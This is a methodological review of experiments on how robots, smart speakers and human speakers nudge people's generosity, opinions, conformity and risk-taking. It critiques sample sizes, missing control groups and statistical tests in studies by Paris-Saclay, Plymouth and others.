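In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides alone how much to give to another, who has to accept it. Since the recipient can't retaliate, a purely selfish player would keep everything, but most people give something. *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients* (Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee, 2026) cites two meta-analyses in which players gave other humans an average of 28 and 30 per cent of the money, and reports that about 40 per cent of players in the standard game give nothing.

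A researcher can turn the game into a test of influence by adding a prompt. A child might get ten marbles to share with another child, and hear a robot say that most children give half. If children who hear this give more than children who don't, the number of extra marbles measures the prompt's influence. Why people give is less clear. Some players are generous, while others do what they think the situation requires, and a prompt could affect either motive.

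Hang, Ono and Yamada (2021), in *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism*, used the dictator game to test a nudge that didn't depend on speech. It relied on the peak-end rule, which says that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. Adults recruited online in Japan watched an animated video of two robots arranging tables and chairs in a meeting room. When one robot's battery ran out, the other shared its own power. This rescue came at the end of the video for some participants and at the beginning for others. Participants then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to the robot that had needed help.

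Among the 136 people analysed, those who saw the rescue last offered 512 yen on average, and those who saw it first offered 409. If the order made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred (p = 0.039). The gap is about 0.36 standard deviations, but the data are reasonably compatible with a true difference anywhere from roughly 5 to 200 yen (the 95 per cent interval), so the effect could be trivial or substantial. A second nudge, which added a scene with a selfish robot, had no detectable effect.

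Everyone in this experiment saw the rescue, so the results can't show whether the video made people more generous than they would have been without it. They only compare two versions of the video. The money was also imaginary, and other evidence suggests that this matters.

Dev and colleagues ran four studies with 451 students in India and the Netherlands. Each student saw pictures of 18 robots, ranging from humanoids to industrial machines, and decided how much of 250 rupees or 10 euros to give to each. In the studies with real money, the researchers picked one of the 18 decisions at random and paid the student the amount kept in that decision.

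| Students | Money | Question | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 in India | Imaginary | How much? | 48% |
| 84 in both countries | Imaginary | How much? | 48% |
| 70 in both countries | Real | How much? | About 35% |
| 75 in both countries | Real | Whether to give, and if so how much? | 18% |

The drop from 48 to about 35 per cent suggests that people are more generous with imaginary money than with real money. It isn't proof, because Dev and colleagues recruited separate students for each study instead of assigning people at random to real or imaginary money. But it is consistent with the more recent of the two meta-analyses, which found that players are much more likely to give humans nothing when the money is real.

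The drop from 35 to 18 per cent is a bigger problem for the method, since the money was real in both studies. In the last one, students were first asked on screen whether they wanted to give the robot anything, and they said no about 61 per cent of the time. The figures imply that students who did give gave nearly half of the money. Apparently people feel they are supposed to enter something in an empty box labelled with an amount, but find it acceptable to refuse when asked a yes-or-no question. The form itself is choice architecture, and it may well have affected how much students gave more than a robot's remark would.

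Students in both countries gave more to robots they found likeable, and likeability predicted giving better than how human the robot seemed or whether students would let it cook, clean or look after their family. But these studies measure generosity towards robots, and a robot that attracts gifts may not be good at persuading people to give to anyone else. The gifts are also hard to interpret because a robot has no use for money. Hang, Ono and Yamada (2022), in *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior*, concede that participants may have wondered who would actually benefit.

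### Asking the same person twice

One way around the problem is to have the robot represent somebody who can use the money. In *The effect of conversation on altruism*, Maalouly, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024) told 60 people in Japan that their partner in the game represented an environmental charity. Half were students and half were older adults whose average age was 66. The partner was a human, a small android called Telenoid or a Bluetooth speaker. Each participant divided 1,000 yen in coins, talked with the partner for ten minutes about life in the year 2220, and then divided the same sum again. All three partners used the same script, which covered flying cars and food shortages.

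Average giving rose from 33 to 45 per cent. Participants believed that whatever they gave would come out of their payment, so they had reason to take the choice seriously, although the researchers later paid everyone in full. But every participant had the conversation, and some might have given more the second time without it, for instance because being asked again suggested that their first answer had been too low.

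Other researchers ask people to revise a choice after hearing advice. In a donation task that Vonschallen and colleagues describe, Ghazali's team had participants make five decisions, each about which of three charities should get one euro. After the first choice, a robot recommended a charity in a prepared message, and the participant could switch. The team measured influence by how often people switched. To keep personal preferences out of the task, they showed only the charities' initials. This made switching easy to observe, but it also gave people little reason to stick to their first choice, so the result may not apply well to decisions they care about.

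A switch is also all or nothing, so Vonschallen and colleagues adapted the task to let people change their choice partly. Their participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each division, the robot argued for a change, answered questions, and let the participant divide the total again. The change in the recommended option's share measures the robot's influence.

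This design has a flaw, however, because the robot always argued for the charity that had received the least. Suppose a participant has no real preference and splits the 100 francs haphazardly into 20, 35 and 45. If the second split is also haphazard, the charity that got 20 francs will get about 33 on average, a gain of 13 francs without any influence from the robot. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a less extreme one. Real participants remember their first answer and usually have some preferences, so the drift would probably be smaller. To measure it, researchers would need a group that divides the money twice without advice. They could also have the robot recommend a charity chosen at random.

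Ratings are easier to collect than either kind of choice. Kalashnikova and colleagues, for example, asked adults to rate their willingness to adopt ecological habits from 1 to 5 before and after a nudge. But participants give up nothing when they choose a higher rating, and they can move from 3 to 4 on buying an electric car without buying one.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose that children decide twice how many of their ten marbles to give away. Between the two decisions, one group hears a robot's prompt, a second hears the same words from a human and a third hears nothing. The results might look like this.

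| Between the two decisions | First gift | Second gift | Change | Change beyond that of the group with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | |
| Human's prompt | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Robot's prompt | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Children in the robot's group gave an average of one more marble the second time. Being asked again accounted for 0.7 of that increase, so the robot's prompt added only 0.3. Without the unprompted group, a researcher would have overestimated the prompt's effect more than threefold. The human's prompt added 0.1, so on these figures the robot was more effective by 0.2 marbles. Without the human's group, the researcher couldn't tell whether the extra 0.3 came from the words or from the robot.

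The subtraction makes sense only if the groups were alike to begin with. If one school class meets the robot and another meets the human, the classes may differ in age, mood or their teachers' views on sharing. Assigning each child at random tends to even out such differences, including those nobody thought to measure.

The choice of human also matters. Children may obey an adult stranger for reasons unrelated to the stranger being human, and they might react differently to another child who used the same words. Such an experiment compares one machine with one sort of person in one role.

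Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021), in *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, came close to meeting all these requirements. They had university students in Milan play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains more by not cooperating, but the two together gain most if both cooperate. Each player had three euros and could keep them or hand them over, in which case the partner received six. The students played a first round online against an unknown partner. About a week later they came to a laboratory, met the partner, who was either a doctoral student or a small humanoid robot called NAO, and learned the result.

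If at least one player had kept the money, a random draw decided whether the partner would comment on the result, for instance with an apology or a reprimand. The students then played again for cash. When the robot commented, 63 per cent cooperated in the second round, compared with 38 per cent when it didn't. With a human partner, the figures were 74 and 56 per cent. The groups whose partner made no comment are the controls, like the children who hear no prompt.

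The comment raised cooperation by 25 percentage points when it came from the robot and by 18 when it came from the human. Finding out whether robots and humans really differ in this effect requires testing the difference between those two increases, which Maggioni and Rossignoli did. After statistical adjustments, they estimated the difference at about 3 percentage points in the robot's favour, with a standard error of 12. The standard error indicates how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and an interval of about two standard errors on each side runs from 21 points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's.

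Maggioni and Rossignoli ran an experiment and analysed data from 305 students, many more than most studies of robots have. The data show that a comment helps, but they are too imprecise to show whether it matters a great deal or not at all if the speaker is a human or a robot. They therefore don't support Maggioni and Rossignoli's conclusion that the effect is the same for both.

### Why twenty children per group are not enough

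The marbles show how quickly precision runs out. Suppose there are 20 children in each group, and that they give 4.0 marbles on average after the robot's prompt and 3.8 after the human's. Suppose also that the standard deviation, or typical spread, within each group is 2.5 marbles. The standard error of the difference is then

2.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.79.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed difference of 0.2, so it runs from about −1.35 to 1.75 marbles. The robot might be much more persuasive than the human, much less persuasive or equally persuasive. The experiment therefore does not show that children obey robots more than people, or that they obey both equally.

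To plan a better experiment, a researcher first decides what difference would be worth detecting. Suppose it is half a marble. Researchers usually want a power of 80 per cent, which means that if the true difference is half a marble, the experiment has an 80 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result. The number of children needed in each group is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 390.

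The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. The last term is the spread divided by the difference. Because it is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many children. With 20 children per group, the true difference would have to be about 2.2 marbles for the experiment to have the same chance of detecting it.

Asking each child twice can reduce the number of children needed. Much of the spread in gifts arises because some children are more generous than others, and measuring the change in each child's gift removes that difference. If first and second gifts have a correlation of 0.8, about 160 children per group are enough, which is still eight times as many as in the example.

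Maalouly and colleagues tested 20 people with each partner and report no significant differences in gifts between the human, the robot and the speaker. The gifts varied so widely that the 95 per cent interval for a difference between any two partners would extend about 18 percentage points in each direction, which is more than the 11-point rise they observed after the conversation. When they split the sample by age, older adults' gifts after the conversation did differ significantly between the human and the speaker, but each of those groups had only ten people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

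Small samples also make it tempting to compare p-values instead of effects. In their 2022 experiment, for example, Hang and colleagues showed 128 people the battery rescue through the eyes of either the robot in need or its helper, then asked how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to a robot and to another participant. The viewpoint had a significant effect on giving to the robot (p = 0.029) but not on giving to the person (p = 0.07). The researchers concluded that the video changed behaviour towards robots and not towards people. But the two p-values are close, and fall on different sides of the conventional threshold of 0.05. Only a test of the difference between the two effects could support the conclusion, and they didn't report one. Kalashnikova and colleagues similarly tested the change in ratings separately for each speaker.

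### Novelty, guesswork and hidden operators

Even a large experiment may measure only how a robot influences people who are new to robots, because most participants have never talked to one. In the study by Vonschallen and colleagues, only one of the 12 participants had any experience with robots. Newcomers may pay unusual attention to what the robot says, in which case its influence could fade once they get used to it. Unfamiliarity can also weaken its influence, since two participants found it hard to talk to the robot at first. Vonschallen and colleagues suggest a warm-up conversation, which would help with the awkwardness but wouldn't show how the robot influences people after six months with it at home. Comparing the robot with a human speaker doesn't solve this problem either, because meeting another human is not a novelty.

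People in experiments also try to guess what the researcher wants, and many act accordingly. Psychologists call the cues that prompt these guesses demand characteristics. A robot in a laboratory is especially likely to provide such cues, because participants know that the researchers put it there and chose its words. In the experiment by Maalouly and colleagues, people heard about rising temperatures and natural disasters and were then asked again for money for an environmental charity. They could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped for. A group asked twice without a conversation would show how much the repeated request contributes, but not how much people gave because the conversation revealed the study's purpose. Making it explicit that refusing is acceptable, as Dev and colleagues did with their yes-or-no question, should reduce the pressure to comply.

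Another difficulty is that the machine often does not act on its own. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a hidden person operates a machine that participants believe is autonomous. This lets researchers avoid speech recognition failures and keep to a script, but the operator can inadvertently vary the timing or tone, particularly if they know what result the team expects. Maggioni and Rossignoli limited this risk by programming NAO's words and movements in advance, so the operator only had to press a button.

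Maalouly and colleagues gave the operator a larger role. The operator, a member of staff, spoke through the android Telenoid from another room, and its head copied the operator's head movements. Participants were told that an artificial intelligence living in a simulation of the future was in control. A person was talking in both the human and the robot groups, so the comparison concerns what the partner looked like and what participants believed about it. It can't show how well a machine would have managed the conversation.

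Vonschallen and colleagues consider the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person operates the robot, unsuitable for studying how autonomous robots behave. They instead connected Pepper to a large language model, which composed the arguments under standing instructions about the task. Because the arguments are not scripted, each participant hears different ones, and those who ask more questions hear more of them. Researchers can still measure whether people follow the robot's advice, but they have to read the transcripts to find out what it said to them.

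## The Paris-Saclay experiments with robots, smart speakers and people

The Paris-Saclay group compared the influence of a robot, a smart speaker and a human in three studies. The machines seemed more influential than the human with children, about equally influential with a first group of adults, and less influential with a second, larger group of adults. But the evidence from the two adult studies is weaker than their conclusions suggest, so they may not contradict each other.

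### Ninety-one children

The first study, *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots*, took place at a private primary school. French-speaking children aged 5 to 10 talked to a Pepper robot, an adapted Google Home or a human, each of which used indirect suggestions to try to influence them. The researchers transcribed the conversations and labelled the children's emotions, interest and understanding. In the first results, the robot and the smart speaker influenced the children more than the human did.

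Kalashnikova and colleagues described the study in 2022 as an experiment on social preferences, the economists' term for how much people care about what others receive. In 2024 they wrote that the speakers had influenced the children's decisions in a game. Le Guel, Marquis and Pajak, the project's economists, presented a companion paper, *Bad nudge, kids and voice assistants*, at a conference on field experiments in September 2020. Its subtitle describes a lab-in-the-field experiment, a controlled experiment run where the participants normally are. In October 2020, Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya and colleagues presented *Children as Candidates to Verbal Nudging in a Human-robot Experiment* to computer scientists.

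In their 2022 paper, Kalashnikova and colleagues interpret this research as showing that machines can influence children's choices. This is a weaker and safer claim than saying that machines influence children more than people do. The 2024 paper describes the comparison with the human as preliminary and reports only its direction.

The sample size also limits what the comparison can show. If each child met one speaker and the three groups were equal, each group had about 30 children. By the power calculation used for the marbles, an experiment of this size can reliably detect only fairly large differences between two groups, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The result could also come from children's excitement at meeting Pepper, or their shyness with an unfamiliar adult, rather than from finding machines more convincing.

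Calboli cites the experiment as evidence that robot nudgers already exist. For that purpose the comparison with the human doesn't matter.

### Forty-nine adults

On two days in December 2021, 49 adults at the Collège des Bernardins each spent 15 minutes with one of the three conversation partners. A hidden operator controlled the two machines. The Google Home played recordings of Pepper's synthetic voice, so both sounded alike. The human partner was a woman from the research team.

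The speaker first asked how willing participants were to adopt five ecological habits, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (they already did it). After some distracting questions, such as how often they replaced their phone, the speaker asked about the five habits again, with a short argument before each question. Half the participants, chosen at random, heard arguments for home-made cleaning products, electric cars and eating less meat, and against tote bags and trains. The other half heard the opposite argument on each habit.

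Kalashnikova and colleagues don't fully use the comparison between people who heard the case for electric cars and people who heard the case against. No control group answered twice without hearing an argument, so a change in one person's rating could come from being asked again. But being asked again should affect both groups equally, so if the first group raised their ratings by more than the second, the difference is evidence that the arguments mattered.

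To compare the speakers, the researchers used the standard deviation of the changes in rating, reasoning that a larger spread means more people changed their minds. They couldn't use the average change because arguments for and against would cancel out. But the spread is a poor measure of influence. If a speaker persuaded all eight people in a group to go up a point, the standard deviation would be zero. If four went up a point and four went down a point for no particular reason, it would be about 1. By this measure, the human had the most influence on three habits and each machine on one, and the researchers tentatively concluded that a machine can influence people as much as a human can.

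The averages they report for each group allow a better comparison. The table shows the average change after an argument for a habit minus the average change after an argument against it. A positive number means the arguments moved people apart in the intended directions.

| Habit | Human | Smart speaker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made cleaning products | −0.67 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Tote bags | −0.15 | 0.79 | −0.18 |
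| Electric car | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Train instead of plane | 0.17 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Less meat | 1.54 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| Average of the five | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Electric cars were the only topic on which all three speakers moved people in the intended direction. Several of the other results are odd. For example, when the human argued against home-made cleaning products, willingness to use them rose by a full point on average. Such results are to be expected with about eight people in each group, because the margin of error on a typical entry is about a point either way. For the five-habit averages it is roughly 0.4, assuming a person's answers to different questions are independent. All three averages are therefore compatible with no influence, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Kalashnikova and colleagues describe the patterns in the smallest groups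 as mere tendencies. Because the study can't show that any of the speakers had an effect, it doesn't show that machines influence people as much as humans do.

The arguments didn't seem to affect people's general commitment either. At the end, the speaker asked whether participants would spend more time and money on ecological problems. In the group that had heard mostly discouraging arguments, 78 per cent said they would spend more time, compared with 68 per cent in the other group. The researchers suggest that people wanted to make up for the harm they had just heard about, but the difference amounts to two or three people. The two groups' answers about money were practically identical.

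The recordings were also meant to help build software that recognises nudges in speech, the subject of Kalashnikova's doctoral thesis, *Towards detection of nudges in Human-Human and Human-Machine interactions* (2024). Ali Mehenni's thesis from the same laboratory, *Nudges in human-machine interaction* (2023), concerns an agent that can personalise its nudges.

### Ninety-eight adults

For the 2024 paper the team recruited 98 French speakers through a Paris cultural association and changed the procedure. Participants first filled in a written survey about seven habits. Then their conversation partner, a machine or a human, made small talk and described situations in which the ecological option took more time or money, such as shopping at a market instead of a supermarket. The partner next repeated the survey questions aloud, each after a nudge, with some quiz questions mixed in as a distraction,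 and finished with more situations like the earlier ones. Each participant now heard only encouraging nudges or only discouraging ones. The human partner, one of three women from the team, read the same script as the machines.

The nudges were also more varied than in 2021, when all of them were appeals to reflection. Some now gave a fact about a habit's consequences, while others were meant to arouse an emotion such as fear or pride. One nudge was a statement that buying French green beans makes a person a responsible citizen, and that the participant's answers showed they were already among the most responsible. Its counterpart was a warning that pesticides used on French beans can cause cognitive dysfunction and respiratory illness.

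The table summarises the nudges and gives the p-value for the change in ratings after each one.

| Habit | Nudge in favour | p | Nudge against | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tote bags | Whales with stomachs full of plastic | 0.002 | Making the bags wastes more water | 0.2 |
| Home-made cleaning products | Fish poisoned by plastic bottles | 0.35 | No safety standards apply to them | 0.58 |
| Electric car | Cheaper to maintain | 0.07 | Batteries need rare metals | 0.0003 |
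| Train instead of plane | Eco-conscious citizens take trains | 0.23 | Railways harm biodiversity | 0.11 |
| Plant protein | More animals are raised for food than there are people | 0.2 | Soya causes deforestation and new diseases | 0.69 |
| Electric scooter | A joke about a funny accident | 0.001 | An example of an accident | 0.0007 |
| French green beans | Responsible citizens buy local | 0.14 | Pesticides | 0.000006 |

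The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test leaves out people whose rating didn't change, ranks the remaining changes by size, and compares the sum of the ranks for increases with the sum for decreases. If ratings only fluctuate at random, the two sums should be similar.

Five of the 14 results have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some false positives are expected with so many tests, so researchers often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. All five results are still significant at the corrected threshold of about 0.0036. So ratings did change between the survey and the conversation for at least some habits.

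Kalashnikova and colleagues conclude that nudges can even move people's opinions away from mainstream ideas, since three of the five significant changes followed discouraging nudges. They think encouraging nudges had less effect because people already rated ecological habits highly. They also suspect that participants had exaggerated their virtue in the survey and felt free to lower their ratings once they heard that less ecological behaviour was acceptable. If so, the nudges changed what people were willing to admit more than what they believed.

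The paper also finds significant changes more often after emotional nudges (four of eight) than after reflective ones (one of six, the nudge about car batteries). A gap this size could easily arise by chance. The two kinds of nudge also concerned different combinations of habit and direction. For example, both scooter nudges were emotional and both electric car nudges were reflective, so a difference between them could come from how people feel about scooters and cars.

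### Did the human have more influence?

The study's best-known result is that the human changed people's ratings on more questions than either machine did. This result comes from 21 further Wilcoxon tests, one for each combination of speaker and habit, which gave these p-values.

| Habit | Human | Smart speaker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tote bags | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Home-made cleaning products | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
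| Electric car | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Train instead of plane | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Plant protein | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Electric scooter | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| French green beans | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.0001 |

Kalashnikova and colleagues count four significant results for the human and two each for the robot and the smart speaker. If no speaker had any effect, 21 tests would still produce about one significant result on average. Only the robot's result on green beans and the smart speaker's on electric scooters pass the stricter Bonferroni threshold for 21 tests, which is about 0.0024. None of the human's results do.

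That doesn't show that the machines had more influence, because Bonferroni is a strict correction and two of the human's results narrowly miss the threshold. But the ranking reverses when the threshold changes, so it isn't a sound basis for a conclusion about the speakers.

Counting significant results is the wrong way to compare the speakers. For tote bags, the p-values are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.07, which are practically the same, yet the results for the human and the smart speaker count as significant and the robot's does not. A p-value also depends on the size of the group, and the researchers acknowledge that the groups were unequal. If more people talked to the human, the human would have more significant results even if all three speakers were equally persuasive. The researchers don't report a direct test of the difference between speakers.

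Each speaker encouraged some participants and discouraged others, but the paper gives a single p-value per speaker and habit. If the tests pooled everyone who met the same speaker, successful nudges in opposite directions would cancel out. For example, if the robot persuaded ten people to raise their rating for electric cars by a point and another ten to lower it by a point, the Wilcoxon test would show no effect.

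### What else could have changed the ratings

As in 2021, the procedure didn't include a group that answered twice without a nudge. The 22 participants the paper calls "not nudged" do not appear to be a control group, because the paper elsewhere describes them as people who did not change their ratings, and the procedure has nudges for everyone.

The figure of 22 is also hard to reconcile with how the team selected participants for its study of emotions. They had to have changed at least two ratings, or one rating by at least two points. Of the 98 participants, 73 met these criteria, and the paper divides them into 51 "nudged" and 22 "not nudged". But all 73 should have changed at least one rating. Perhaps the 22 moved in the opposite direction from their nudge. In any case, 51 out of 73 is not a success rate of 70 per cent, because the team chose the 73 for having changed their answers.

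The move from paper to speech could also have changed the ratings. In 2021 the speaker asked for both ratings aloud, but in the later study people gave the first on a form and the second aloud, in front of cameras and two members of the team. Someone who circles a 3 for electric cars in private might say 4 in front of others. If people are more eager to impress a human than a smart speaker, their answers will change more with the human regardless of the nudge, which could even produce a false difference between the two.

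Ratings of electric scooters changed significantly after both nudges, but the p-values don't show in which direction. The joke meant to encourage people and the warning meant to discourage them were both about accidents, so both may have put people off. Or people may have answered differently aloud than on paper. If ratings moved the same way in both groups, the smart speaker's strongest result would be little evidence that it can steer people towards a chosen option.

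The survey question on green beans quoted in the paper is about willingness to buy imported beans, while the spoken question is about beans grown in France. A loyal buyer of French beans might answer 1 to the first and 5 to the second without any change of mind. This is probably just a slip in the printed examples. According to the paper, the questions were the same, and if the scale had flipped, ratings should have changed sharply among people who heard the case for French beans, which they didn't. Still, the robot's strongest result concerns this habit, so it would be good to confirm that participants were asked the same question both times.

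### Interest, confidence and irritation

Three students in their early twenties labelled the participants' emotions from the audio, with two students labelling each conversation. They chose from 17 labels, such as amusement, doubt and irritation, and agreed with each other fairly well. More than half of the segments fell into the broad class of joy, which included interest. That isn't surprising, because people had signed up for a study about ecology and talking machines.

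Participants whom the paper counts as nudged sounded more interested than the others during and after the nudges. They had sounded less confident before any nudge. The difference in interest is hard to interpret, since people may be easier to persuade when they're interested, or may sound interested because an argument has just made them think. The difference in confidence is more useful because it came first. If it holds up, a machine that detects hesitant speech could pick out the people who are easiest to influence.

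It may not hold up, however. The team compared all 17 labels at five stages of the conversation and reported only the labels with significant results. That makes 85 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. The smallest p-value reported for a difference between the two groups is 0.003, which is too large to pass a correction for 85 tests.

People sounded more irritated with the smart speaker than with the human once the nudges began (p ≈ 0.000002 at that stage). They also lost interest in both machines. Those who talked to Pepper started out more interested than those who talked to the human, but by the final stage they showed a lack of interest far more often. Kalashnikova and colleagues suggest that people were disappointed when they discovered the machines' limits, such as not being able to answer questions. Some may also have been disappointed to get a smart speaker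 instead of a humanoid robot.

People also talked much more to the human. The average number and length of their turns imply that participants spoke for about six minutes with the human, three with the smart speaker and two and a half with the robot, although all three used the same script. If the human did have more influence, it could be because people like talking to humans, or because they spent longer discussing each nudge. Kalashnikova and colleagues think that people felt freer to discuss their disagreements with a human.

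In 2023 the same group published two analyses of how participants spoke in the recordings. Participants spoke faster, in longer utterances, and with more filled pauses such as "euh" to the human than to the robot. They spoke to the smart speaker mostly as they did to the robot, although women's pitch followed the same pattern with the smart speaker as with the human. The group concludes that people have a style of speech for addressing devices. Pepper's face and arms apparently didn't lead people to talk to it as they would to a person, which makes it less likely that adults respond to its suggestions as they would to a person's. But this evidence is indirect, because people can speak stiffly to a machine and still take its advice.

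### Age, task and stakes

The adult studies don't establish whether the human, the robot or the smart speaker is the most persuasive, so they don't show a reversal between 2021 and 2024. The contrast between children and adults may be real, and age is the obvious explanation. An experiment reported by the University of Plymouth provides some independent support for it. Children aged seven to nine often repeated robots' obviously wrong answers, while adults largely resisted.

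But the children and adults also did different tasks. The children made decisions in a game, while the adults rated their willingness to adopt habits they had probbeen hearing about for years. In 2021, participants gave trains the highest initial ratings of the five habits, and those ratings hardly changed. The ratings for trains did not change significantly in 2024 either. People who have already made up their minds are difficult to nudge, no matter who is speaking, and a person who starts at 5 can't go any higher. Adults might be as open to a robot's suggestions as children if they had to decide something unfamiliar.

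The stakes differed too, since a decision in a game at least affects the game, whereas the adults' ratings committed them to nothing. It isn't clear how this would affect the results. With nothing at stake, people may follow any suggestion, or they may say whatever makes a good impression on the person in front of them, which would favour the human. The human's role also changed, from an adult talking to children to a researcher talking to other adults, many of them over 45.

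To separate these explanations, researchers could have children and adults play the same game with the same three speakers, and include a group that hears no nudge. An easier first step would be to reanalyse the 2024 ratings by comparing, for each speaker, people who heard encouraging nudges with those who heard discouraging ones. This would remove any effect of being asked twice or of answering aloud that was the same for both. With 98 people in six groups, the margin of error for a single habit would still be around 0.7 points. Averaging over all seven habits would narrow it, and a large difference between the human and the machines should be detectable.

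## Other experiments on persuasion by robots and conversational AI

The children and adults in the Paris-Saclay studies did different tasks, so their results can't show how much age matters. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) gave both age groups the same task in *Children conform, adults resist*, the experiment that the University of Plymouth reported. Among adults, they found a clear difference between the influence of robots and that of people, which is rare in this field.

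### Robots that give the wrong answer

Vollmer and colleagues repeated a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. In each of 18 rounds, participants say aloud which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The others in the room answer first, and in 12 of the rounds they all name the same wrong line. Asch's students went along with the group in about a third of those rounds. The right answer was easy to see, so psychologists think the students conformed to fit in, not because the group had convinced them.

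Sixty adults took the test alone, with three people secretly working for the researchers, or with three NAO robots, the small humanoids that Maggioni and Rossignoli also used. The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were about a fifth as high among people who sat with the human group as among those who worked alone. The robots had no detectable effect. The 95 per cent interval runs from a drop of about a third in the odds to more than a doubling, so the robots may have had a little influence, but much less than the people did.

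The 43 children, aged seven to nine, took the test either alone or with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, children who worked alone scored 87 per cent and those who sat with the robots scored 75 per cent. Of the wrong answers from the group with robots, 74 per cent matched the robots' answers. The children did no worse in the rounds where the robots answered correctly, so excitement about the robots can't easily explain the drop.

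The robots seem to have a real but moderate influence on children, swaying about one answer in eight. This result is less certain than the p-value of 0.002 suggests, because the standard error is about what one would get by treating each child's 12 answers as independent. A child who gives in once is probably more likely to give in again.

Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with a group of human peers, so the experiment can't show whether children follow robots more or less readily than they follow other children. They left out this comparison because it is hard to train children to act as accomplices. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues reply that this would still be a kind of influence, since robots outside the laboratory usually belong to somebody too.

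The adults' resistance may not extend to other situations. They could judge the length of the lines for themselves, but a robot may well have better information than they do about the price of coffee. The robots were also only 58 centimetres tall, and adults may not care about fitting in with them. The evidence on adults is mixed, since a 2017 experiment by Xu and Lombard found that adults did conform to a majority of robots.

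### A doll that suggests breaking the rules

Agreeing with a robot about the length of a line has no consequences, but *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a talking doll could change children's views of right and wrong, and whether it could get them to disobey an adult. The doll, a commercial toy called My Friend Cayla, looked and sounded like a small girl. A researcher used a phone to control what it said.

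Forty children aged 4 to 10 first judged whether five actions were "OK" or "not OK". Two were moral matters, hitting and teasing another child, and three broke social conventions, such as wearing a costume to daycare. One group then played noughts and crosses with the doll and another played with an adult. Both groups judged the same actions again after hearing their partner call each one "OK". A third group judged the actions twice without a partner, a comparison that the Paris-Saclay studies of adults lacked.

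Children changed more answers to "OK" with the adult than without a partner (p = 0.004). The doll's effect was weaker and barely significant (p = 0.048). Oddly, the doll had a significant effect only on moral questions, and the adult only on questions about conventions. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children may have been testing how the doll would react. But each group had only 12 to 14 children, and only the adult's overall effect passes a Bonferroni correction for the six tests, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

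In the second task, a researcher gave each child a box with a treat inside, asked the child not to look in it and left the room for five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult urged the child to look, starting with "Did you hear that?" and ending with an instruction to open the box. Six of the 12 children with the adult opened it. Of the other 19 children, 11 had no partner and eight had the doll, and only two of the 19 opened it. The children with the doll waited an average of four minutes and 58 seconds.

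Several children told the doll off. One called it "very naughty" and moved the box further away. They seem to have treated it as a younger child who didn't know the rules, which may explain its failure better than its being a machine. The human partner was an adult because the researchers thought it unethical to train a child for the role, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from the effect of being human. Eight children are also too few to rule out that a quarter of children would obey such a doll.

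One boy never adopted the doll's judgements and often scolded it, but said afterwards that it always told the truth. Children's ratings of the doll's truthfulness and intelligence didn't predict whether they followed it, which is another reason to measure people's behaviour rather than their stated opinions of the machine.

### Risk, caution and authority

Robots can influence adults when the right answer is less obvious. In *Robots to the Rescue* (2025), Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues had 172 students play a game in which each click inflated an on-screen balloon and earned a penny. Students could bank the money at any time, but they lost that balloon's earnings if it burst first. Each student played 30 balloons and received raffle tickets according to their total.

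A balloon could burst at any point up to about 128 clicks, and every point was equally likely. The chance of surviving *k* clicks is therefore about 1 − *k*/128, and a player who always stops after *k* clicks earns an average of

*k* × (1 − *k*/128) pence per balloon.

Stopping at 64 clicks earns the most on average, 32 pence. Stopping at 40 earns about 27.5 pence, and stopping at 25 earns about 20.

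Students played a balloon-pumping game either alone or beside a Pepper robot that explained the rules and then commented on their choices. The robot discouraged 61 students from taking risks ("I think you are risking too much") and encouraged 60 ("Why did you stop pumping?"). Students with the discouraging robot clicked 37 per cent fewer times than those who played alone (95 per cent interval, 27 to 47 per cent) and burst a third fewer balloons.

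The robot made the students more careful, and as a result they earned 36 per cent less in this game. Gummerum and colleagues see a possible use for such robots in programmes against problem gambling and other risky behaviour, where caution usually helps. The experiment shows that a robot can influence adults, but not that the influence was good for them.

The students' response may still have been sensible. They didn't know when balloons were likely to burst, and the robot had just explained the game, so they could reasonably have taken its warning as information. No group received the same warnings from a person or as text on the screen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the robot from that of the words.

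The encouraging robot had no detectable effect, and the interval for the effect runs from 14 per cent fewer clicks to 8 per cent more. In 2021, by contrast, Hanoch and colleagues found that a robot's encouragement made people take more risks than they did alone or beside a silent robot. Gummerum and colleagues planned their study around a 23 per cent increase taken from that experiment, well outside the new interval.

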